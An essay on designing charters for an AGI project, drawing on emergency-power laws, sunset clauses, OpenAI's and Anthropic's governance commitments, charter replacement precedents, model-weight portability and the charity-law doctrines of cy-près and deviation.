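In the early 1970s the US Senate set up a committee to consider ending the national emergency President Truman had declared in 1950, the only one it knew was in force. The committee found four in force, including one over a postal strike in 1970, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). In response, Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a watchdog group's fact sheet, lists the act's three main safeguards. An emergency would expire after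 a year unless the president renewed it, Congress could end one without the president's signature, and Congress would consider ending each one every six months.

None of these has worked well. Presidents renew emergencies by publishing a short notice. Congress lost its power to end an emergency without the president after a 1983 Supreme Court decision, which Dayton (2023), in *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system*, blames for breaking the system. Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* describes how both houses voted in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority to override him.

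The National Emergencies Act requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but it doesn't say what happens if Congress misses the deadline. A Senate committee considered the Iran emergency twice in 1980, and the Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting for the next 25 years. By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. It ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before the Biden administration had planned to end it.

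The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them within the previous year, and 24 of those were more than ten years old. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property. In September 2026 President Trump renewed the emergency over the September 11 attacks (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

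The situation is less alarming than these numbers make it sound. Most of the old emergencies let the president impose economic sanctions on foreigners, and presidents have ended many others. Still, an Act meant to make emergencies temporary made them very easy to continue.

The same list includes emergencies that presidents declared to get around an expiry date. When the export control law lapsed in the 1980s and 1990s, they used emergency declarations to keep its regulations in force. They did so again in 2001, and the government was still renewing that emergency in August 2025. So if an AGI project's charter has both a sunset clause and a general emergency power, the leadership may use the emergency power to keep whatever the sunset clause was supposed to end.

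In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) urges Congress to begin limiting these powers. The Brennan Center proposes that an emergency end after 30 days unless Congress approves it, and that every renewal also require approval. This would be a large improvement because the emergency would lapse if Congress did nothing.

But a vote can become a formality. Israel has been in a declared state of emergency since 1948, and its parliament votes on renewal. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* argues that renewal has become routine, even though the courts have limited what the government can do with its emergency regulations. A leadership with a loyal majority on its board could also have its emergency powers renewed routinely.

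### Raising the bar at each renewal

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written in response to the September 11 attacks, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator" to stop renewals of emergency powers from becoming routine. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that people with a reason to be sceptical would see the evidence.

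Section 37 of South Africa's constitution, as set out in Acts Online's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996), limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of members, and later ones need 60%. Each extension can last at most three months, and the Assembly must hold a public debate before it votes.

The rules differ most when support for an emergency is broad but not overwhelming. The table assumes that the same share of legislators supports the emergency at every vote, and that the executive always wants to continue it.

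| Steady support | US National Emergencies Act | South Africa's section 37 | Ackerman's escalator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | No limit | 21 days | Two weeks |
| 55% | No limit | 21 days and three months | Two weeks and two months |
| 65% | No limit | No limit | Two weeks and four months |
| 75% | No limit | No limit | Two weeks and six months |
| 85% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The American column never changes because the president needs only enough support to sustain a veto, which is just over a third of either house. Section 37 ends an emergency that has lost majority support, but one with 60% support can continue indefinitely. Ackerman's rule forces the government to persuade some of its opponents within months.

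The drawback is that a minority could end the emergency powers during a real emergency. If nine governments ran the project with one vote each, an 80% threshold would require eight of them, so two could refuse to renew powers that the other seven badly needed. One of the two might be under pressure from the thief. This is less dangerous if the emergency stop is separate from the emergency powers, so that when the powers lapse, the leadership has to return to the ordinary rules but the machines stay halted.

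Weighted votes could defeat the escalator. In MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought, the eight founding members other than the United States together hold 15% of the equity. If all the equity carried votes, the other shareholders could cast 85% of the votes and keep renewing an emergency over the objections of all eight. An escalator for an international project should therefore count governments as well as shares.

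The leadership could also declare a new emergency whenever the old one was about to fail a vote. In a mild American precedent, President Obama declared an emergency in 2012 that protected the same Russian uranium property as one from 2000, which then expired. A charter can prevent such replacements by counting all days of emergency within, say, two years toward a single limit, whatever reasons the leadership gives. The periods should probably also be shorter than Ackerman's, since a project may change more in two months than a country does.

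South Africa's constitution also lets courts rule on whether a declaration of emergency or its extension is valid. No emergency law may excuse officials from liability for unlawful acts or depart from section 37 itself. A court must review any detention within ten days, with the detainee present. An AGI project's charter could similarly entitle any director whom the leadership locks out during an emergency to a hearing before an outside tribunal within ten days.

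The escalator has had little testing. South Africa's government has never declared an emergency under section 37 of the constitution. For the Covid-19 pandemic it declared a national state of disaster, which lasted from March 2020 to April 2022, under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it a month at a time without a vote in parliament. The statute did not let the government suspend constitutional rights, so the government wasn't simply evading section 37, but leaders who have two routes tend to take the one with fewer votes. The charter should say that no clause except the emergency clause gives the leadership emergency authority.

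Leaders might also exploit a crisis to change the charter, since a crisis can make them more popular. Albert and Roznai, in *Emergency Unamendability*, recall that President George W. Bush's approval reached 90% after the September 11 attacks. They ask whether constitutions should bar amendments during an emergency, as France's does while the integrity of its territory is under threat. They acknowledge that a bar can also prevent useful amendments, but an AGI project has less need to amend its charter in a crisis if the charter already contains emergency powers. The bar should also cover the election calendar, since all three presidents in Versteeg and colleagues' data who tried to stay in office by delaying an election succeeded.

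### Do expiry dates lead to real review?

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. The other two covered court orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones. Congress gave new expiry dates to these and to a 2004 provision on suspected foreign terrorists with no proven link to a group. It renewed all three in 2010 and 2011 without major changes.

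In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using the business-records provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The next expiry date, 1 June 2015, gave critics leverage. The provisions lapsed for a day before Congress restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and the Senate failed to agree on a renewal.

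The expiry dates did help, but only after a leak. Earlier renewals went through while the public and many legislators didn't know what was being renewed. An AGI project's overseers would have the same problem if the leadership decided what to tell them about its use of a power. The charter could require the leadership to give the overseers a full record of each use before a renewal vote, and make the renewal invalid if the record turns out to be false.

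Canada's parliament refused a renewal even though there had been no such scandal. In 2001 it gave the police powers of preventive arrest and compelled questioning, with a five-year limit, and in February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them. The government held a minority of seats at the time. Parliament restored the powers in 2013, when the governing party had a majority.

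The broadest evidence concerns government agencies rather than emergency powers. Colorado passed a law in 1976 under which agencies would close unless the legislature voted to keep them, and 35 other states soon passed similar laws. Richard Kearney's survey of the states, published in 1990, found that about a third had since repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system, in which a commission with its own staff does the reviews. This suggests a deadline leads to real review only if somebody has the time and money to carry it out, though states that were keener on reviews may also have been more willing to pay for them.

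How long a power should last depends on what it allows. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* recommends that laws passed after a crisis expire after four to five years, and suggests that such a limit on the 2001 authorisation of military force might have prompted an overdue debate about the war on terror. Four to five years is far too long for a power to skip a safety rule at an AGI project, but it might suit a routine policy on security clearances.

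### Promises to review the charter later

Founders who don't trust their own judgment can make the whole charter temporary. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his proposal, did this successfully. Its founding governments signed interim agreements in August 1964, when the United States was far ahead in satellite technology. Comsat, an American company, managed the system and began with 61% of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would stay above half. They also required a report by January 1969 on permanent arrangements, which were meant to take effect a year later.

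The members missed that target by three years, but the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes in the new board of governors, and management passed in stages from Comsat to an international staff. The leading country therefore gave up formal control of a project it had dominated. It needed the other members, though, because a satellite link requires a ground station at both ends, and some of them were developing their own satellites.

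The United Nations had less success. Article 109 of its Charter provides for a conference to review the Charter. If none had met by the General Assembly's tenth annual session, the question would automatically go on that session's agenda. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to choose the time, but the conference has never met. Any change it proposed would need ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, which have little reason to reopen a charter that gives each of them a veto.

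MacAskill's draft treaty is closer to Intelsat because it is also interim, but it doesn't say what happens if the members can't agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045. Presumably the interim rules would continue, with 52% of the equity American-owned, so the United States could keep its advantage by rejecting every proposal. By then it might need the other members much less than it needed partners for satellite calls.

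A better clause would penalize whoever benefits from delay. For instance, if the deadline passed without an agreement, no country could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the project could not train a more capable model until the members had settled permanent terms. The cap would give the United States a reason to agree, and the halt would give the other members one. Both penalties need to take effect well before the project could ignore them, and five years after AGI may be too late.

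### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

Other clauses depend on an event instead of a date. The best-known example in AI is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions, so it said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would be set in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

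This was an unusual promise, since companies rarely commit to letting a rival win. It was also very hard to enforce. OpenAI would judge whether the rival shared its values, whether it was careful enough, and how likely it was to succeed. The rival could not demand help because it wasn't a party to the promise. The clause also fits a race with a clear leader better than the one that took place. If OpenAI gave itself a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gave a rival 55%, it could reasonably say that nobody had come close before it did.

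OpenAI never announced that the trigger condition had been met. Its 2026 principles leave the promise out, according to *Their principles*, a critical blog post that calls it the "merge clause" and the most distinctive thing in the original Charter. The promise might have done harm if the company had handed its staff and computers to a project that only looked careful, but OpenAI should have weighed that objection in public before dropping the promise.

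The compliance condition explains why such a promise is fragile. The company gains most from breaking it when it falls due, because AGI is close and the company may have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the promise in 2018. Founders who want a future project to stand aside would have to bring the rival, or a government, into the agreement and give it a remedy. They could, for example, sign a contract under which the project's computing suppliers move their capacity to the rival when an outside panel certifies that the trigger has been met.

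### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, has more detailed triggers. It ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to substantially help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. In the first version, the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic's board had to approve any changes and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it did not need the Trust's consent.

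Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 and added thresholds for AI that could do the work of a junior researcher or greatly speed up AI progress. In March 2025 it separated these into two levels. It first applied the policy's stronger safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not shown that the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold, but it read its own rule cautiously and applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. Eight days earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that the standard no longer covered some employees with access to systems handling the model weights.

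The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3 of the policy dropped the promise that Anthropic would pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, and replaced it with public safety plans and regular risk reports. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the world might become less safe. This argument is serious, but the company could equally have made it in 2023, when it was much further from having to keep the promise.

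On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amendment to its S-1 filing that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up, and Anthropic based its statement on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Including expectations is good drafting because it lets the duties begin before the danger arrives.

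It is encouraging that Anthropic declared the threshold met at all, but the declaration is weaker evidence than it looks. METR had published its doubts about Anthropic's earlier assessment five days before, so the company was already under outside scrutiny. A company that is selling shares also may not mind telling investors that its research is speeding up. By then the promise to pause was gone, so founders need to entrench the consequences of a trigger at least as firmly as the threshold, and to require an outside body's consent to change either.

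### Who decides that the trigger has fired?

Like most trigger clauses, Forethought's proposed convention depends on someone declaring that the threshold has been crossed. The US government would then have to pause for one month, so it has a reason to recognize the crossing late. MacAskill's draft treaty doesn't say who would appoint its expert committee on the arrival of AGI, or who may call on it. If AGI arrived in 2030 and nobody declared it, the members could put off their permanent arrangements from 2035 to 2045.

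Several outside evaluators would be safer than one. Suppose three evaluators test a model, and each reports a crossing 80% of the time when one has occurred and 10% of the time when none has.

| Reports needed to set off the duty | Chance of catching a real crossing | Chance of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% |

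A report from one evaluator is a sensible trigger for a short halt, since a false alarm would delay work by a few days. Reports from two would suit a lasting duty, such as moving the model weights to a more secure site. The calculation holds only if the evaluators make independent mistakes, which they won't if they all run the same tests or depend on data that the leadership selects.

The leadership can also prevent a finding that a model has reached the threshold by delaying tests or refusing access. The charter could therefore require evaluators to certify every 90 days that the project's best model, even if it is used only internally, remains below the threshold. The special duties would begin if no certificate arrived, which would give the leadership a strong reason to let the evaluators in. Emergency powers should instead lapse unless somebody votes to keep them.

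The evaluators would then have a great deal of power, because they could impose burdensome duties by doing nothing. A project could guard against a lazy or hostile evaluator by letting the outside tribunal appoint a replacement within a few days, but the duties should stay in force in the meantime.

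## Can leaders escape the charter by moving the project to a new entity?

A charter binds the organisation that adopted it, but an AGI project's power comes from its staff, computers, models and money. Its leaders may be able to transfer these to an organisation that never adopted the charter. They could do this without amending the charter, so its thresholds and waiting periods for amendments would not apply.

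### Replacing a constitution without amending it

The United States replaced its first constitution in much this way. The Articles of Confederation allowed changes only if Congress agreed and "the legislatures of every state" confirmed them, according to the text that the Heritage Foundation quotes. One state could therefore block any change, and in 1782 Rhode Island blocked a tax on imports that Congress badly needed. In 1787 a convention met in Philadelphia, supposedly to revise the Articles, and wrote a new constitution instead. As RAND's *Must All Join?* explains, Article VII let the new constitution take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so. Special conventions ratified it, which also bypassed the state legislatures.

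Klarman (2011), in *The Founding Revisited*, calls the Philadelphia convention illegal, because amendments had to come from Congress and win the approval of all thirteen states. Rob Natelson, a legal scholar who defends the framers, replies that Congress voted to send the new constitution to the states and that all thirteen ratified it within three years. But Rhode Island, the last to join, had little choice. It ratified in May 1790, by two votes, after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

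Amending the Articles of Confederation required all thirteen states, but nine were enough to replace them. Members of an AGI project could get around its charter in the same way. Suppose that seven of the nine founding governments in MacAskill's draft treaty signed a new treaty and took the chip suppliers and most of the staff with them. The other two could keep the old rules, but their project would have little left to work with. If the new project trained the most advanced models, the seven would be breaking their promise not to do so elsewhere, but the other two might be unable to do anything about it.

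Replacement was arguably the right remedy in 1787, since a single state could block any amendment. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez used replacement to remove the institutions that could check him. The 1961 constitution provided for amendments and general reforms, both of which went through Congress, where his opponents had a majority. It did not provide for a constituent assembly. In January 1999 the Supreme Court nevertheless allowed a referendum on whether to convene one, reasoning that the people kept the power to make a new constitution. Voters approved the assembly in April with turnout below 40%, and in July Chávez's supporters won more than 90% of the seats with little more than half the vote.

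The court had tried to limit the assembly by denying that it held original, unlimited power. The assembly claimed that power anyway and curbed Congress in August. In December, after voters approved the new constitution, it dissolved both Congress and the court that had allowed it to meet.

An AGI project's leaders could hold a staff vote to "refound" the project and declare that the result outranks the charter. In Roznai's theory, the power to found a constitution ranks above the power to amend it, which would help the leaders if they could pass off the staff as the founders. So a charter that names who can replace it, as Germany's Basic Law does, should also say how those people would elect an assembly to write the new one.

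Leaders can also replace a constitution while calling the change an amendment, and Colombia's Constitutional Court has tried to prevent this. In 2003 it held that the power to amend the constitution does not include the power to replace it, even though the constitution has no unamendable clause. Under the test it later developed, judges identify a defining element of the constitution and ask whether the amendment replaces that element with something opposite or wholly different. The court relied on this doctrine in 2010 to block President Uribe's bid for a third term, reasoning that twelve years in office would let one president shape too many of the bodies meant to check him.

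The test is a good model for a charter because it depends on a change's effect, not its label. But it only applies to people who use the amendment procedure. Colombia's own 1991 constitution came from an assembly that the previous constitution did not provide for.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept and what moved

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. That nonprofit still formally controls the business, but over ten years most of the staff, the technology and the rights to future profits moved out of it.

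OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed in California, includes its original certificate of incorporation. The certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to its charitable purposes and barred its income and assets from benefiting any director, officer or other private person. If the nonprofit closed, anything left after its debts had to go to another tax-exempt organisation or to a government. But the certificate did not require the nonprofit to employ researchers or to keep the technology they produced.

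OpenAI's 2016 bylaws gave outsiders no vote. The directors were the only members, and the members elected the directors, voted on any sale of substantially all the assets, and alone could amend the bylaws. A full board had seven directors and a quorum was four, so three people could carry an ordinary vote. The nonprofit told the tax authorities in 2016 that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops", as Beaty (2024) reports in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, but the board could later change that intention.

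In 2019, OpenAI moved staff and technology into a new for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which soon employed most of the staff. OpenAI (2019) said it needed billions of dollars for computing and talent, and that no existing legal structure it knew of balanced fundraising against the mission. Investors and employees could earn a capped return, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so $100 million could earn up to $10 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

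Some of the nonprofit's assets moved too. The certificate forbade giving them away for private benefit but allowed an exchange. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says the nonprofit received a stake in the subsidiary equal to the assets' fair market value, based on an independent valuation. If so, the nonprofit lost no money. But the property "irrevocably dedicated" to charity was now mostly a financial interest in a company, and the nonprofit's control of the technology depended on its board's right to direct that company.

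The nonprofit also changed its purpose clause. Its 2015 certificate committed it to seek to "open source" its technology when applicable, but its April 2020 certificate committed it only to seek to "distribute" the technology (OpenAI, 2025, a motion that quotes both versions).

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him as a director. The bylaws allowed both, since the members could remove a director without giving a reason and the board could remove officers, but they could not make the staff stay. By the following Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). If they had all left, the board would have controlled a company with 23 employees.

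The employees' threat to quit was credible because they had somewhere to go. Their letter, quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, said that Microsoft had promised everyone a job at a new subsidiary run by Altman. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's supercomputers and had a licence to use its technology, so the people, the machines and much of the knowledge could have come together again outside the nonprofit within weeks. Altman returned as chief executive in five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

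The staff organised quickly and almost unanimously, as Weingast's theory would require, but against the board, whose job was to check the leader. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reports that the signatories accused the board of telling managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true under a charter that puts humanity ahead of the company, but it is hard to tell people whose jobs and savings depend on the company. Critics later blamed the employees' financial stakes for the revolt. OpenAI's lawyers call that unsupported and argue that the nonprofit came out stronger, with five new independent directors, a whistleblower hotline and a tougher policy on conflicts of interest.

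In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI (2024) argued that it again needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. In the 2025 letter, its lawyers added that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the existing structure, and that the investments it had secured depended on changing that structure soon.

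The funding terms were a form of precommitment, but they worked against the charter. By the time the directors considered the change, the company had already taken money on terms that made it expensive to keep the old arrangement. To prevent this, founders could bar the leadership from signing any contract that penalises the project for keeping its charter.

The 2015 certificate had no clause on control of a subsidiary because no subsidiary existed then. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that giving up control would nevertheless violate the certificate's purpose clause and exceed the nonprofit's legal powers. No court has settled the question. In 2026, the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026).

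In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI's board reversed its earlier plan and kept the nonprofit in control. It announced at the same time that it would drop the cap on profits. In a letter to staff (OpenAI, 2025), Altman wrote that the cap made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not among many strong competitors.

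His reasoning leaves out the case the cap suited best. Suppose the caps for all investors and staff added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure, and the nonprofit received everything beyond that. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit owns 26% of the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
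| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The table leaves out the nonprofit's own capped stake under the old structure and its right under the new one to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. With these figures, the nonprofit does better under the new structure only if the company pays out less than about $1.35 trillion. An ordinary stake is therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI remains one of several competitors, but if OpenAI pulls far ahead, the old cap would have given the nonprofit most of the gains.

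Microsoft became a slightly larger shareholder than the nonprofit, with about 27%. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI would have licensed AGI in a way that kept investors from profiting from it, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft now keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including AGI models that an independent panel has verified.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove all the company's directors through a special class of shares, Class N. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) calls this the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Critics of the 2024 plan, in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), still consider the result contrary to the charity's mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

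The main weakness of OpenAI's arrangement is that the Foundation's own board can give up the Class N shares, as the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms. OpenAI also put nearly all the Foundation's directors on the company's board, to avoid "fragmented governance". A year later, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sat on both boards, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*. Those nine would be deciding whether to free a company they also direct from the Foundation's control.

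OpenAI has a serious justification for all this. It raised about $137 million in cash donations, which would not have paid for its later models, and if it had kept its original structure, companies with no charitable mission might have built AGI first. But its leaders could make that argument at every step, and it would have supported almost any change that brought in money. Founders who expect to need billions should decide at the start what they will never give up to raise money.

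### Attaching the charter to the assets

Britain already has a legal form that prevents some of this. Since 2005, founders have been able to form a community interest company, which may not transfer assets for less than their market value unless the recipient is a charity or a similarly restricted body, or the transfer benefits the community. Dividends to private shareholders can't exceed 35% of the profits available for distribution. If the company closes, its surplus assets go to another restricted body, and its members can't vote to turn it into an ordinary company.

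OpenAI's 2019 exchange would probably have passed the market-value test. An asset lock of this kind protects the value of what a charity owns, so a charity can sell its laboratory at a fair price and then hold only money. An AGI charter needs a stricter rule for a few named assets, namely the weights of the most capable models, the chips that run them and the unpublished research behind them. The project could not sell or license these at any price without a guardian's consent. This would make borrowing more expensive, because lenders could not seize the chips if the project failed to pay.

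The guardian could own the weights and research and license them to the operating company, under a licence that ends if the company breaks the charter. If OpenAI's nonprofit had done this in 2019, and had limited what it licensed to Microsoft, its directors would have had more bargaining power in 2023. The staff could still have left, but they would have had to start again without the models. The guardian could also abuse this power, so a tribunal should have to confirm the breach before the licence ends.

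Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI needs the OpenAI Foundation's written approval to sell material assets, change its mission or issue most new kinds of voting shares. The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. That notice period is only about a third of the time that the overseers needed in the earlier illustration of waiting periods. Neither requirement expressly covers copying the weights or licensing them to a partner. Anthropic's trust has a right to notice of some major corporate changes.

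A stricter clause would apply the Colombian test by contract. It would require consent before anyone copies, licenses or moves a model above a stated capability to a computer outside an approved list. It should also cover any series of transactions that together have this effect, so that the leadership can't move the project in pieces too small to need approval.

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee oversees OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", which don't include Microsoft, although Microsoft has access to the same technology. A charter could avoid this gap by defining an affiliate as any organisation with a copy of the weights, whoever owns that organisation, and applying its duties to all affiliates.

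A contract generally binds only the people who sign it, so each recipient would have to accept the charter's duties and promise to impose them on the next one. If one recipient broke that promise, a later buyer who knew nothing about the charter might be free to use the model, and the project could only sue the recipient for money. That remedy would be inadequate if the model were worth more than the recipient could pay.

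Departing staff are harder to deal with. Founders shouldn't try to stop them from leaving, because California law voids most agreements that keep employees from joining a competitor, and a charter relies on staff who can resign when leaders break it. Founders could instead bind the organisation that hires them. The project's contracts with its investors and computing suppliers could say that if one of these companies hires the project's leaders and more than a third of its staff within 90 days, the new unit must adopt the charter. If Microsoft had signed such a clause, OpenAI's staff could still have left in protest, but Altman could not have used their departure to escape the nonprofit's rules. A supplier is most likely to agree to this while several are competing for the project's business.

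### Why weights are hard to tie down

Model weights are harder to keep within one entity than land or money. Land can't be moved, and buyers can find the duties attached to it in a public register. Money can be moved, but banks keep records, and a court can order them to freeze an account. Weights are a file, and if a model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer the one-terabyte file in under 14 minutes. Copying also leaves the original in place, so an auditor who finds the weights where they should be still doesn't know whether there is a second copy.

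The law protects owners of model weights less than it protects owners of land. Copyright may not cover weights, since no person wrote them. Trade secret law protects them, but only while they stay secret.

Leaders may not need to copy the model file. Researchers who remember how they built a model can build another with enough chips, and they can train a new model on the old one's answers (distillation). A charter could define its protected models to include any that learned from the project's models or its unpublished methods. Proving that a model fits the definition would require the new organisation's training records, which it would have a strong incentive to withhold.

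Weights also go out of date, so a duty attached only to today's best model would, within a year or so, restrain a model that few people wanted. Founders therefore need duties on the organisation too, which will build the next model, and on the chips, which are bulky, countable and need a large power supply. Leaders could still rent other chips abroad or from a partner.

More capable AI would make this kind of escape easier. In 2023 Altman's return depended on hundreds of people willing to leave with him. If AI did most of the research, copying the weights would also copy most of the workforce, and a leader would need only a handful of loyal staff and enough chips to run the AI.

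## What should happen when the mission no longer fits the facts?

OpenAI's leaders defended each change to the company's structure by citing new facts, such as the cost of computing or the number of competitors. Some of those facts were real, and founders should expect parts of any charter to stop making sense. Charity law has dealt with this problem for centuries, because people leave money for purposes that later become impossible or pointless. A court can adjust such a purpose, but only under conditions that stop trustees from spending the money however they like.

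### Cy-près and deviation

Under the doctrine of cy-près, a court can change a charitable purpose that has become unworkable to one as close as possible to the original. *Beyond Donor Intent* explains that, under the traditional rules, whoever asks for the change must prove that the purpose is impossible or impracticable, that it is charitable, and that the donor had a general charitable intention, meaning that they would rather see the trust continue on new terms than end.

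Section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that 31 American states had adopted by 2015, presumes the general intention, so courts no longer have to guess at it. A court may act if a charitable purpose becomes "unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful". *Restricted Charitable Gifts* explains that a fund for curing a disease has an impossible purpose once someone finds the cure, and that a purpose may be wasteful if the endowment earns far more than the programme needs. A court can't act merely because someone could put the money to better use.

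Section 413 also lets the court override a clause that would give the property to private people if the purpose failed, unless the property would return to a living donor or the trust is less than 21 years old. An AGI project's charter shouldn't contain any such clause, because leaders who would receive the assets if the mission failed would have a reason to let it fail.

A related doctrine, deviation, lets a court change how a trust operates while keeping its purpose. Under section 412, the court can do this if the donor did not anticipate the circumstances and the change would further the trust's purposes. It can also change administrative terms that have become impracticable or wasteful. The official comment, which the Kansas Judicial Council reprints, says the aim is to modify "inopportune details" to serve the donor's broader purposes. Deviation is usually easier to obtain than cy-près,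 so it matters whether the court sees a term as a purpose or a detail.

English law allows changes more readily. Under the *Charities Act 2011*, a charity's purpose can change if others have adequately provided for it, if it uses only part of the money, if it has become harmful, or if it is no longer a "suitable and effective" way to use the property. The court or the regulator, the Charity Commission, must then consider the spirit of the gift, how close the new purpose is to the old one, and whether the new purpose suits present conditions.

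The American code lets trustees, beneficiaries and the donor apply for a change, while the English Act obliges trustees to seek one when the case requires it. That duty is useful if the trustees are comfortable with an obsolete rule.

### A gift that grew too large

Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left most of her estate to help the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. Her main asset was oil stock, which the tax authorities valued at about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the shares for more than 21 times that amount, leaving the trust with $253 million.

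The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the trust's income, served five counties. According to its own account, *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, it was now giving far more to Marin, the richest, than to the other four combined. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) describes how the foundation tried to change this. Its rules let it vary a donor's terms without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote of its distribution committee. In January 1984 four members voted to relax the Marin restriction, two voted against and one abstained.

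The foundation then asked a court to apply cy-près. It argued that spending all the money in Marin was "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient", but not that the county had run out of charitable needs. The judge excluded evidence about needs in the other counties. To show inefficiency, the foundation's staff had to criticise grants they had praised for years, which enraged the recipients. After nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned as trustee.

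Some supporters of the change had not joined the settlement, so the court still had to rule. In August 1986 it held that inefficiency does not make a purpose impracticable, and found that Buck had wanted the money to stay in Marin "irrespective of its value". The trust paid the lawyers' fees, which came to more than $12 million.

The ruling looks right under the law at the time. In 1983 the foundation's director had written that worthwhile requests in Marin exceeded the trust's income. Dissatisfaction with the case helped persuade reformers to add "wasteful" to the Uniform Trust Code, but the new word might not have helped the foundation, since Marin could use the money. The restriction was also looser than it seemed, because Buck's will required the trust to spend the money in Marin but didn't say that only residents could benefit. The court later funded a research centre on ageing there.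 The Marin Community Foundation's *Our History* reports that the trust has since given more than $1 billion in the county and is still worth more than $1 billion.

### A gallery that ran out of money

Albert Barnes kept his collection of modern art in a gallery in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. His trust document required the paintings to stay "in exactly the places" they occupied when he and his wife died. Over the half century after his death in 1951, his restrictions on investment and a long series of lawsuits drained the endowment. Donors in Philadelphia offered to help raise $150 million if the collection moved into the city and the board grew from five members to fifteen.

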